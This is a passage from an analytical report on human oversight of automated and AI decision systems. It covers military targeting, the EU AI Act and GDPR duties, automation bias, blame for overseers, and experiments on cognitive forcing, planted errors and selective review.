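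The group's second proposal might do more. Before winning a contract, a company would have to document the data its system was trained on, the system's known failure modes and where it was suitable for use. A reviewer who knows that a model was not trained on any images of southern Iran has a reason to check its suggestions there, and five extra seconds of review cannot provide that reason.

Others regard a "human in the loop" as false comfort. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, writes in Military Times that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure". His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often stopped with poorly explained error messages, and the operator had to press P to proceed. Operators pressed P dozens or hundreds of times a day, so they also pressed it when the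 fault was real. Six patients received overdoses, and three died.

Dickerson says that the illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight. This is true only if the illusion leads people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Even a poor reviewer catches some errors, which helps as long as the reviewer seldom rejects good recommendations. But a commander who believes that someone is checking every target may accept a faster pace or a less reliable system, and the extra errors could easily outnumber the ones the reviewer catches. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

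Kahn also thinks the phrase creates a false sense of security, but she is more hopeful about the technology. She points out that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the computer flies the launch better and manual corrections make crashes more likely. They follow an instruction in their flight manual to stay out of the loop while monitoring closely. Kahn wants militaries to manage automation bias through testing, training and doctrine, which they control to an unusual degree. But the catapult is a favourable example, because launches are much alike and engineers can test the computer thoroughly, whereas a target list may include a building whose use changed ten years ago.

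In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, disputes the assumption that human judgement is worth preserving. He argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons clearly and controls fear and anger, while real soldiers are biased, tired and frightened. He expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with the laws of war better than people do.

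Heller also rejects Heyns's idea that the machine makes the decision to kill. He argues that a weapon carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so when it kills, those people have decided to kill. He would therefore replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", in which people judge whether to approve the weapon rather than each shot.

Past accidents support much of what Heller says about people. The crew of the *Vincennes* had accurate data and misread it under stress. Minab may support him too, since officers reportedly ignored warnings to check, whereas a machine could be programmed not to strike any site whose record was more than a year old. But human failings do not show that machines will do better, and "eventually" is a forecast. A fragile weapon can also pass every certification test and then operate on an outdated map. The people who certify it are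 subject to the same biases that Heller describes, although they have more time than a soldier in combat.

Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that democracies may find it easier to go to war if fewer soldiers and civilians die. This objection has nothing to do with accuracy. He replies that most weapons developed in the past century have also made it easier to go to war.

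His central claim is testable if militaries record how often people and machines choose wrong targets, but there is little sign that they do so well enough. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than who decides. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the technology arrived, but the number and kind of strikes may also have changed, so the software did not necessarily cause the rise.

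## What does the law ask of the overseer, and who answers when oversight fails?

The European Union's AI Act covers many civilian systems whose recommendations can change a person's life, but it does not apply to military targeting. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives as examples software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates loan applicants. The Act classes such systems as high-risk and divides responsibility for their oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. When a bank buys a credit-scoring program, the bank is the deployer, and the overseer will usually be one of its employees.

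### What providers must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

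The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or override or reverse its output
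- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

An inspector can check a stop button by pressing it, but it is much harder to check whether overseers can detect a malfunction, because that requires a test with real people and a system that is actually failing. The physicians who listened to heart sounds had full power to reject the AI's advice, but most did not notice it getting worse.

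Nothing on the list requires a person to approve each output. A system that acts by itself while someone watches could comply, so Article 14 generally allows a human on the loop as well as a human in the loop. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks may matter, since two-person crews in Skitka's simulator studies made as many errors as people working alone. But the rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match in those fields could do great harm.

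### What deployers must do, and when

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

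Article 26 does not mention time for review, so a deployer could give a well-trained employee full authority and then assign them 400 cases a day. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes a manageable workload, but the text leaves this open.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

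The delay came partly because the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. McClune's (2026) complaint in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, that companies must provide a competent overseer but nobody tells them exactly how, is fair for now.

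### Who has to counter automation bias?

Article 14 of the AI Act appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias, according to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They found little in the Act's legislative history to explain why it names only that bias.

They also criticise the Act for expressly requiring only the provider to make overseers aware of automation bias. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the training and the choice of overseer, which also affect how readily people defer to a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore read the two articles together, so that the deployer's duty to supply "necessary" training and support includes countering automation bias wherever the deployer controls its causes. This reading is plausible, but courts can't confirm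 it until the duties apply.

A provider might try to comply with Article 14 by adding a warning to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier consider this a serious risk and argue that a warning should not be enough, because the article requires effective oversight. The experiments support them, since Skitka's students and the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had reason to know the machine could be wrong and still followed it.

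The Act also mentions the risk that an overseer will rely too much on a machine, but not the risk that they will reject good advice. In the earlier worked example, the more careful overseer reviewed 1,000 recommendations from a 95 per cent accurate machine, corrected 20 errors and created 9.5. If the provider then added alarming warnings that raised the catch rate from 40 to 50 per cent and the false override rate from 1 to 4 per cent, the overseer would correct 25 errors but create 38. Accuracy would fall from 96.05 to 93.7 per cent, yet the provider could cite the higher catch rate as proof that it had reduced automation bias.

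Laux and Ruschemeier see the same incentive and note that the extra errors would harm the deployer and the people affected. They also suggest a more sympathetic interpretation, that lawmakers would rather tolerate some human mistakes than let decisions gradually pass to machines.

Enforcement will be difficult because one bad approval proves very little. The overseer may have checked carefully and made an honest mistake. Showing a bias usually takes many decisions or an experiment, and re-creating an office's working conditions would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had learned about automation bias and how quickly they made their decisions. If the records showed an employee confirming hundreds of refusals at five seconds each, an expert could cite them as evidence of bias.

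Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring program whose provider considers its results fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the program selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the program fails the provider's test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed ratios. An overseer who approved the list may have deferred to the machine or made a reasonable judgement about a small sample.

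Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Most of the standards are unfinished, so there is still time to do this. The best evidence would come from testing each oversight arrangement with real overseers, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require such costly testing for every high-risk system.

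Some systems could escape these duties because a provider can decide that a system in one of the listed fields isn't high-risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. People may defer to such a system anyway, and no authority has to check the provider's assessment before launch.

### When does a human step count?

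Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person consents. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects.

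Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations have a reason to add a person to the process, whether or not that person does anything useful. In guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), European data protection authorities say that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement".

The leading judgment, *Case C‑634/21* (2023) of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay a loan and sent the scores to banks, which decided whether to lend. SCHUFA could therefore argue that it had only supplied information for decisions the banks made.

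The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The Court also worried about a gap in protection. As TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains, if only the bank's step counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its score, and the bank lacked the information to do so.

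Even if a bank employee had the right to approve a loan despite a bad score, that was not enough to make the process human, because the Court looked at what usually happened. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could one day comply fully with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

In its SCHUFA judgment, the Court did not specify how often a bank must depart from the scores before it no longer counts as drawing strongly on them. Any such rate would be hard to interpret, because even an excellent independent reviewer would rarely depart from a machine that was nearly always right. It would be better to have people decide some cases without the score, as the Wisconsin bail trial did, and measure how much the score changed their decisions. The Court did not need such evidence, because it relied on the German court's description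 of how banks used the scores.

*Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes two options for employers under the country's reformed rules. They can involve a person meaningfully in a decision, in which case the rules on automated decisions don't apply, or they can automate the decision and provide the safeguards the law requires. An employer that wrongly believes its reviewers are meaningfully involved may therefore provide neither real review nor the safeguards.

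In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement, and called for clearer law (UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026)). According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available.

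The committee's standard is demanding. If independence means reaching a view that the machine has not influenced, many ordinary approval screens would fail. The Greek teachers who saw a wrong grade before choosing their own had all the information they needed, yet the proposed grade seems to have influenced most of them. The committee can only recommend changes, and some legislatures have required much less. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes a 2025 Virginia law that requires some "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions as an example of the most minimal form of human oversight.

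### Twelve assumptions about overseers

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has examined why oversight that looks adequate on paper fails in practice. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) rejects 12 common assumptions. Two of them are that machines will stay within the conditions they were built for and that they will hand over control when something unusual happens. Three others are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that suit the role.

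The other seven assumptions are about how people and machines work together. People assume that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that a supervised decision isn't automated, and that overseers have the authority and the tools to override the machine. They also assume that explanations improve oversight, that people and machines do better together, and that a person can make up for a defective system.

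Several of the EDPS's examples show how an organisation could meet a formal requirement and still have no effective oversight, though the EDPS does not offer its analysis as legal interpretation. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

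Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when they did not match. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because managers set targets for the number of notices. Teaching these employees about automation bias would have helped little, because their employer wanted them to approve the notices.

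An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests that this can happen without explicit targets. In it, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. So an alert, well-trained overseer who works for the deployer may still do little to protect the applicant, whose rights Article 14 is partly meant to safeguard.

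The EDPS picked its real-world cases because oversight had failed in them, so they can't show how often oversight fails. The cases do support the EDPS's most practical suggestion, which is to presume that a process is automated whenever operators rely heavily on the system's recommendations. The deployer would then have to plan for errors as if no one were checking the system's output.

### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

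Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, goes further and argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies. As Crick summarises it, Green found that the policies often assume people can do things that evidence suggests they can't do reliably, while giving false reassurance about flawed or controversial algorithms.

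A rule requiring human review does harm if it reassures a government into using a program it should have rejected. An agency might hesitate to let an inaccurate program refuse benefits by itself, but accept the program once a caseworker has to confirm each refusal. If the caseworker catches few of the errors, the rule will have helped bring a bad program into use without making it much safer. It may also shift attention from whether the agency should use the program at all to whether the caseworker did their job.

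The Zurich experiment showed a small version of this effect, in that being able to adjust an algorithm made people more willing to use it but slightly less accurate. But choosing a prediction aid in a laboratory is very different from a government buying software. Green makes a convincing argument about incentives but does not measure how many bad systems agencies have adopted because someone promised to supervise them.

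Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. Writing a human reviewer into the procedure would no longer be enough. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

Green's proposal does not hold the agency's existing decisions to the same test. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. A strict burden of proof could keep unaided human judgement in place simply because nobody has to justify it. The proposal would be fairer if agencies also had to publish error rates for the process they wanted to replace.

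Some evidence may also be unavailable until a tool is in use. Allegheny County's hotline workers were good at spotting families whose scores were too low, but researchers learned this only because the tool malfunctioned after the county had adopted it. A silent trial with planted errors could provide some of this evidence earlier, though it would not show how workers handle failures that nobody thought to plant.

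### What is the person there to do?

Green's argument is strongest if the overseer's job is to correct errors. Three American law professors, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that some people in the loop do this, while others give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the person affected, take responsibility, slow the process down, or help people deal with the system. A low catch rate matters less for overseers who are there only to do these other jobs.

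These other jobs still have requirements. A caseworker who explains benefit refusals doesn't need to be more accurate than the software, but does need to know why it refused the claim. Otherwise the caseworker can only offer a reason that sounds plausible, which may be worse than admitting that nobody knows. The bank in the SCHUFA case would have faced this problem, because it did not have the logic behind the score.

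Respect for dignity may require that someone listens to the applicant before the decision. Many people would value being heard even if it rarely changed the result. But if the caseworker cannot change the result, the meeting is only for show, and an applicant who discovers this could reasonably feel insulted.

Slowing a process down is the least demanding job an overseer can have. A Robodebt employee who approved every notice without reading it would still have limited how many went out each day, leaving more time for complaints to arrive and for someone to notice a pattern. But a daily limit in the software could have done this more cheaply.

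The jobs can also conflict. A caseworker who takes time to hear each applicant will process fewer claims, and one who fears blame may stick to the machine's recommendation because it is easier to defend. In a passage the EDPS quotes, Crootof and colleagues warn that a hybrid system can "foster the worst of both worlds", where human slowness delays a fast algorithm and human bias makes a consistent one inconsistent.

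Their account answers part of Green's objection, because a reviewer who catches few errors may still be worth having. But the burden of proof he places on agencies largely remains. It could be reasonable to require an agency to state what the reviewer is there to do and show that the reviewer can do it. For error correction, the evidence would be how often the reviewer catches errors and how often the reviewer wrongly overrides the software. For giving reasons, it might be a check of whether caseworkers' explanations match what the software did.

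### The moral crumple zone

Of all an overseer's jobs, taking responsibility is the easiest to assign without giving the person the means to do it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that title. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over what went wrong. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

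Philosophers and lawyers have also worried about the opposite problem, a "responsibility gap" in which a machine causes harm and nobody is answerable (*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025)). Putting a person in the loop seems to close this gap by providing someone to hold responsible, but that is the wrong person if they couldn't have prevented the harm.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS notes that US investigators criticised Uber as well as the driver, because the company had not done enough to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

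The driver was partly at fault, because watching the road was her job and she could have done it. But Uber had asked one person to stay alert for hours beside a machine that seldom needed her, which people are known to do badly. Elish's idea requires only that the operator's share of the blame exceed their share of the control, so it can apply even when the operator is partly at fault. The Tempe case is a fairly good example, and the reprimand that an Army board recommended for the Patriot director is perhaps a better one, since the director was following a procedure that commanders had improvised during a war.

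A fair way to judge an overseer would be to compare them with other people who have the same information, time and authority. In Anthropic's study, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. If programmers at work did nearly as badly, an employer who dismissed one for approving a dangerous command would be punishing normal performance, and would learn nothing about why the approval step had failed.

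Holding overseers personally responsible makes more sense when they have real control. eDiscovery Today's *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* (2026) quotes a writer named Lawson, who says that when lawyers review AI output, human approval is sometimes "more like a liability arrangement" than a safety mechanism, since everyone knows whose name will appear in the disciplinary ruling. But a lawyer can normally look up the cases cited in an AI-written brief and refuse to file it. A Polish employment adviser had far less control if a manager had prohibited changes. The lawyer has a better excuse if the firm judges its staff by how quickly they approve documents, which eDiscovery Today says gives them a reason not to reject anything.

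The AI Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer. This should help, because a regulator will have to ask whether the deployer gave its staff enough training, authority and support. But the Act does not stop a company that has paid a fine from disciplining the employee who approved the AI's recommendation.

Companies can also pass blame to one another. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less powerful and less able to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Who that is depends on the failure. A hospital is better placed than any one of its radiologists to notice out-of-date cut-offs like those in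 the London breast-screening trial.

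## What makes human oversight work better?

To improve oversight, an organisation can improve the conditions in which overseers work or change which decisions reach them. Recent frameworks mostly concern the conditions. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary on medical AI that names four: overseers need an understanding of the system, enough time to check its output, the authority to reject its advice and the practical ability to step in.

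People with the authority to reject an AI's recommendation may still find it hard to do so in practice. A doctor may be entitled to reject an AI's advice to do a biopsy, but doing so means documenting and justifying the decision, reassuring the patient, and risking liability if the AI turns out to be right (BMJ Future Health, 2026). Much smaller burdens also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Making rejection as quick as approval is probably the cheapest improvement available to many organisations.

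An overseer who can intervene may still not want to. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a list of requirements that also includes self-control, which means being in a fit state to do the job, and suitable intentions, which means being motivated to do it properly. The Robodebt employees, whose managers set targets for the number of debt notices, had little reason to look for errors.

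These lists are based more on argument and past failures than on experiments that vary one condition at a time. They are useful for spotting a hopeless arrangement, but not for predicting how well a reasonable one will work.

### Explanations

One way to give overseers knowledge is to have the machine explain each recommendation. This could help them spot a bad recommendation if its explanation is visibly bad, but a fluent explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

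*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. If software flags two invoices as duplicates and shows them side by side, a reviewer can check the match in seconds. But checking an AI's claim that a patient's results resemble sepsis takes much the same judgement as making the diagnosis.

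*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) cites studies, including one by Bansal and colleagues (2021), that found explanations had only a small overall effect on accuracy. But the average effect can be small because explanations help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues compared explanations with cognitive forcing, which adds a step meant to make people think, such as waiting for the AI's suggestion. They looked separately at the cases where the AI was wrong. Online participants saw pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace, to cut carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate 75 per cent of the time. Some participants had no AI, some saw its suggestion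 with simple supporting information, and others also had a cognitive forcing step. The table shows how often the 199 participants in the analysis picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the rate at which people caught the AI's errors, but they still did much worse on the meals it got wrong than people with no AI. Forcing barely changed accuracy across all meals, which implies that people who caught more errors also rejected slightly more good suggestions.

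People who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple explanations. A company that picked the design its users preferred might therefore pick one with a low catch rate.

A newer trial had a better result. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), 240 trainee teachers in China chose a teaching plan and the reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. Two groups received AI advice that was sound for six scenarios and misleading for the other six. One group recorded their own choices before seeing the advice, while the other saw the advice first and later got a prompt to reread the scenario.

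When the advice was misleading, those who judged first got both the plan and the reason right 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for those who saw the advice first. Those who judged first did about as well as a third group that had no AI. When the advice was sound, those who judged first were right 65.2 per cent of the time and those who saw the advice first 66.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

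Judging first raised accuracy by an estimated 16.2 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by 1.0 point when the advice was right. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that judging first would raise overall accuracy unless the AI was right more than about 94 per cent of the time. The real threshold is very uncertain, because the true loss when the advice is right could be zero or more than ten points. But the calculation shows why a remedy that looks impressive when half the advice is wrong may do little when the AI is rarely wrong.

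Judging first did not similarly protect the people who classified heart sounds. This may be because the trainee teachers had committed to a reason as well as an answer, and could check both against the written scenario. Someone who thinks they heard a faint murmur has less to check their answer against. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed, particularly among people who don't much enjoy demanding thought.

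Laboratory studies may also exaggerate automation bias, the problem that cognitive forcing is meant to solve. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. All four had experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs, while many of the nine used online workers who had little reason to check carefully.

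Judging first is also impractical for an AI agent's plan, because writing a separate plan would take much of the time the agent was supposed to save. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested asking reviewers questions about the plan instead. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and some did both.

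The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to users' mental load. Asking what-if questions as well may have been no better, or even worse. Users wrongly thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Someone supervising a coding agent might similarly be asked whether the plan assumes that a backup exists. Whether this would bring the same benefit would need testing, since a flawed essay plan is very different from a dangerous command.

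### Showing the machine's state

Questions about a recommendation don't help much if the overseer has misunderstood what the machine is doing. A display of the machine's mode should show what the machine will do next. The Patriot director who readied the launchers needed a warning that the first one ready would fire, and the word "automatic" alone would not have made that clear.

*Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* suggests that clinicians who oversee AI agents may need to see the system's current state, what it has done, what it is set to do next, and when it will stop or call for help. The suggestion is sensible, but a study of professionals' views can't show how many errors such a display would prevent. Accidents and simulator studies provide strong evidence that operators need this information, but much weaker evidence for any particular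 display.

Displays can also show how uncertain the machine is, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Showing people an AI's confidence made no significant difference on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, while accuracy ratings helped physicians in a later trial. A confidence figure is useful only if it is right for the current conditions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with AI-equipped ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent depending on the operator. Five patients are very few, but a single accuracy figure on the screen would have misled some of those operators.

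Showing reviewers how often the machine has recently been right would avoid this problem if somebody knew that figure. In medicine, it may take months to learn whether a recommendation was right.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

An organisation that can't wait for real errors to come to light can plant some. In airport baggage screening, software occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and afterwards reveals that the threat was artificial. Managers learn how many threats their screeners catch, and the screeners get practice with objects they may never see in a real bag.

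The same method could work for AI recommendations. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 recommendations a day and one in 100 is a planted error. After 20 working days, the reviewer will have seen about 40 planted errors. If they caught 16, their estimated catch rate would be 40 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 25 to 55 per cent. A team of 25 reviewers would see 1,000 planted errors in that time, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about three points. So an organisation can find out fairly quickly whether its review process works, but it should be slow to rank individual reviewers.

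Planted errors must look real, or reviewers will learn to recognise the fakes. They must also be harmless if a reviewer approves them, which is easy to arrange for a computer command but harder for a medical recommendation that another doctor might act on. Reviewers who expect a test may start rejecting good recommendations, so the organisation needs to track these false overrides as well.

A deeper limitation is that planted errors only test for failures somebody has already thought of. Engineers testing the people who supervise driverless taxis might not have thought of a pickup truck towed backwards at an angle. So a high catch rate on planted errors is good evidence that reviewers will catch familiar failures, but weaker evidence that they will catch new ones, which are the main reason for having a person there.

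### Training, rotation and practice by hand

Planted errors can also be used to train clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which clinicians receive deliberately wrong AI advice, so that they practise checking it against the patient. This seems more promising than a general course on AI, because clinicians learn what a failure looks like in their own work. But nobody yet knows how large the benefit would be or how long it would last.

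General training has a poor record so far. Warnings about automation bias did not reduce errors of omission in Skitka's simulator, and physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still followed flawed advice. Training may also need to correct different biases in different people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the main problem for amateur fact-checkers was too much confidence in their own information, which telling them that the AI was reliable would not have addressed. In an earlier experiment by Agarwal and others, radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight.

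Rotating overseers should help if they are tired. But in Anthropic's approval study, testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so frequent breaks would not have been enough.

Boredom may be harder to fix. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive, felt little connection with the students and could not tell whether their corrections made any difference. When the researchers changed the interface, a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and tutors liked being able to share examples with one another.

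The tutors still doubted that their work mattered, with some reason, because the lecturer updated the assistant with their feedback only once, a problem that a better screen can't solve. The study was small and did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, but it suggests that telling overseers what happened after they intervened would be a simple improvement.

Practising without the machine is meant to prevent deskilling, but it leads to worse results if the machine improves people's work. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than those without it. If a similar service screened 100,000 women and read 10 per cent of the mammograms without AI to keep its radiologists in practice, it could expect to find about 14 fewer cancers. Radiologists could instead practise on old scans whose results are known, which would not affect any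 patient and would measure their unaided skill.

### Letting the machine decide some cases

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran a workshop in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make.

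Under selective review, the machine decides the cases it can handle and passes the rest to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky ran an experiment in July 2024 to work out which cases to pass on. They asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers.

They also saw an estimate by OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 70 per cent of the statements given a probability of 70 per cent were true.

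Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true. Anyone who simply follows the AI will be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), the larger of the two numbers. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements that people get right after seeing *x*. A statement should go to a person only if:

*V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

The results at three values of *x* show how this works:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who see the probability |
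|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was uncertain and worse when it was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide when its probability was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, and to have people decide the rest. Because *V*(*x*) already includes the effects of people's biases and lapses in effort, this method doesn't require a full theory of why people make mistakes.

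In September 2024 the researchers tested several policies on new participants:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its help | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Having people decide every case with the AI's help was one point worse than using the AI alone, while having them decide only the uncertain cases was 1.6 points better. Deciding only the uncertain cases also took less than half as much human time, an average of 20 seconds per statement instead of 45. People gained almost nothing from seeing the AI's probability on uncertain cases, probably because they can learn very little from a figure near 50 per cent.

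If a law or organisation requires people to make every decision, simpler information may be enough. Participants who saw only one of three probabilities, much like a red, yellow or green light, were right 72.5 per cent of the time, about the same as those who saw the exact probability.

People did badly on the confident cases partly because they trusted themselves too much. In the first experiment, 29 per cent of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Participants also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was completely uncertain. But the researchers estimate that spending less time did only modest damage, and that overconfidence mattered much more.

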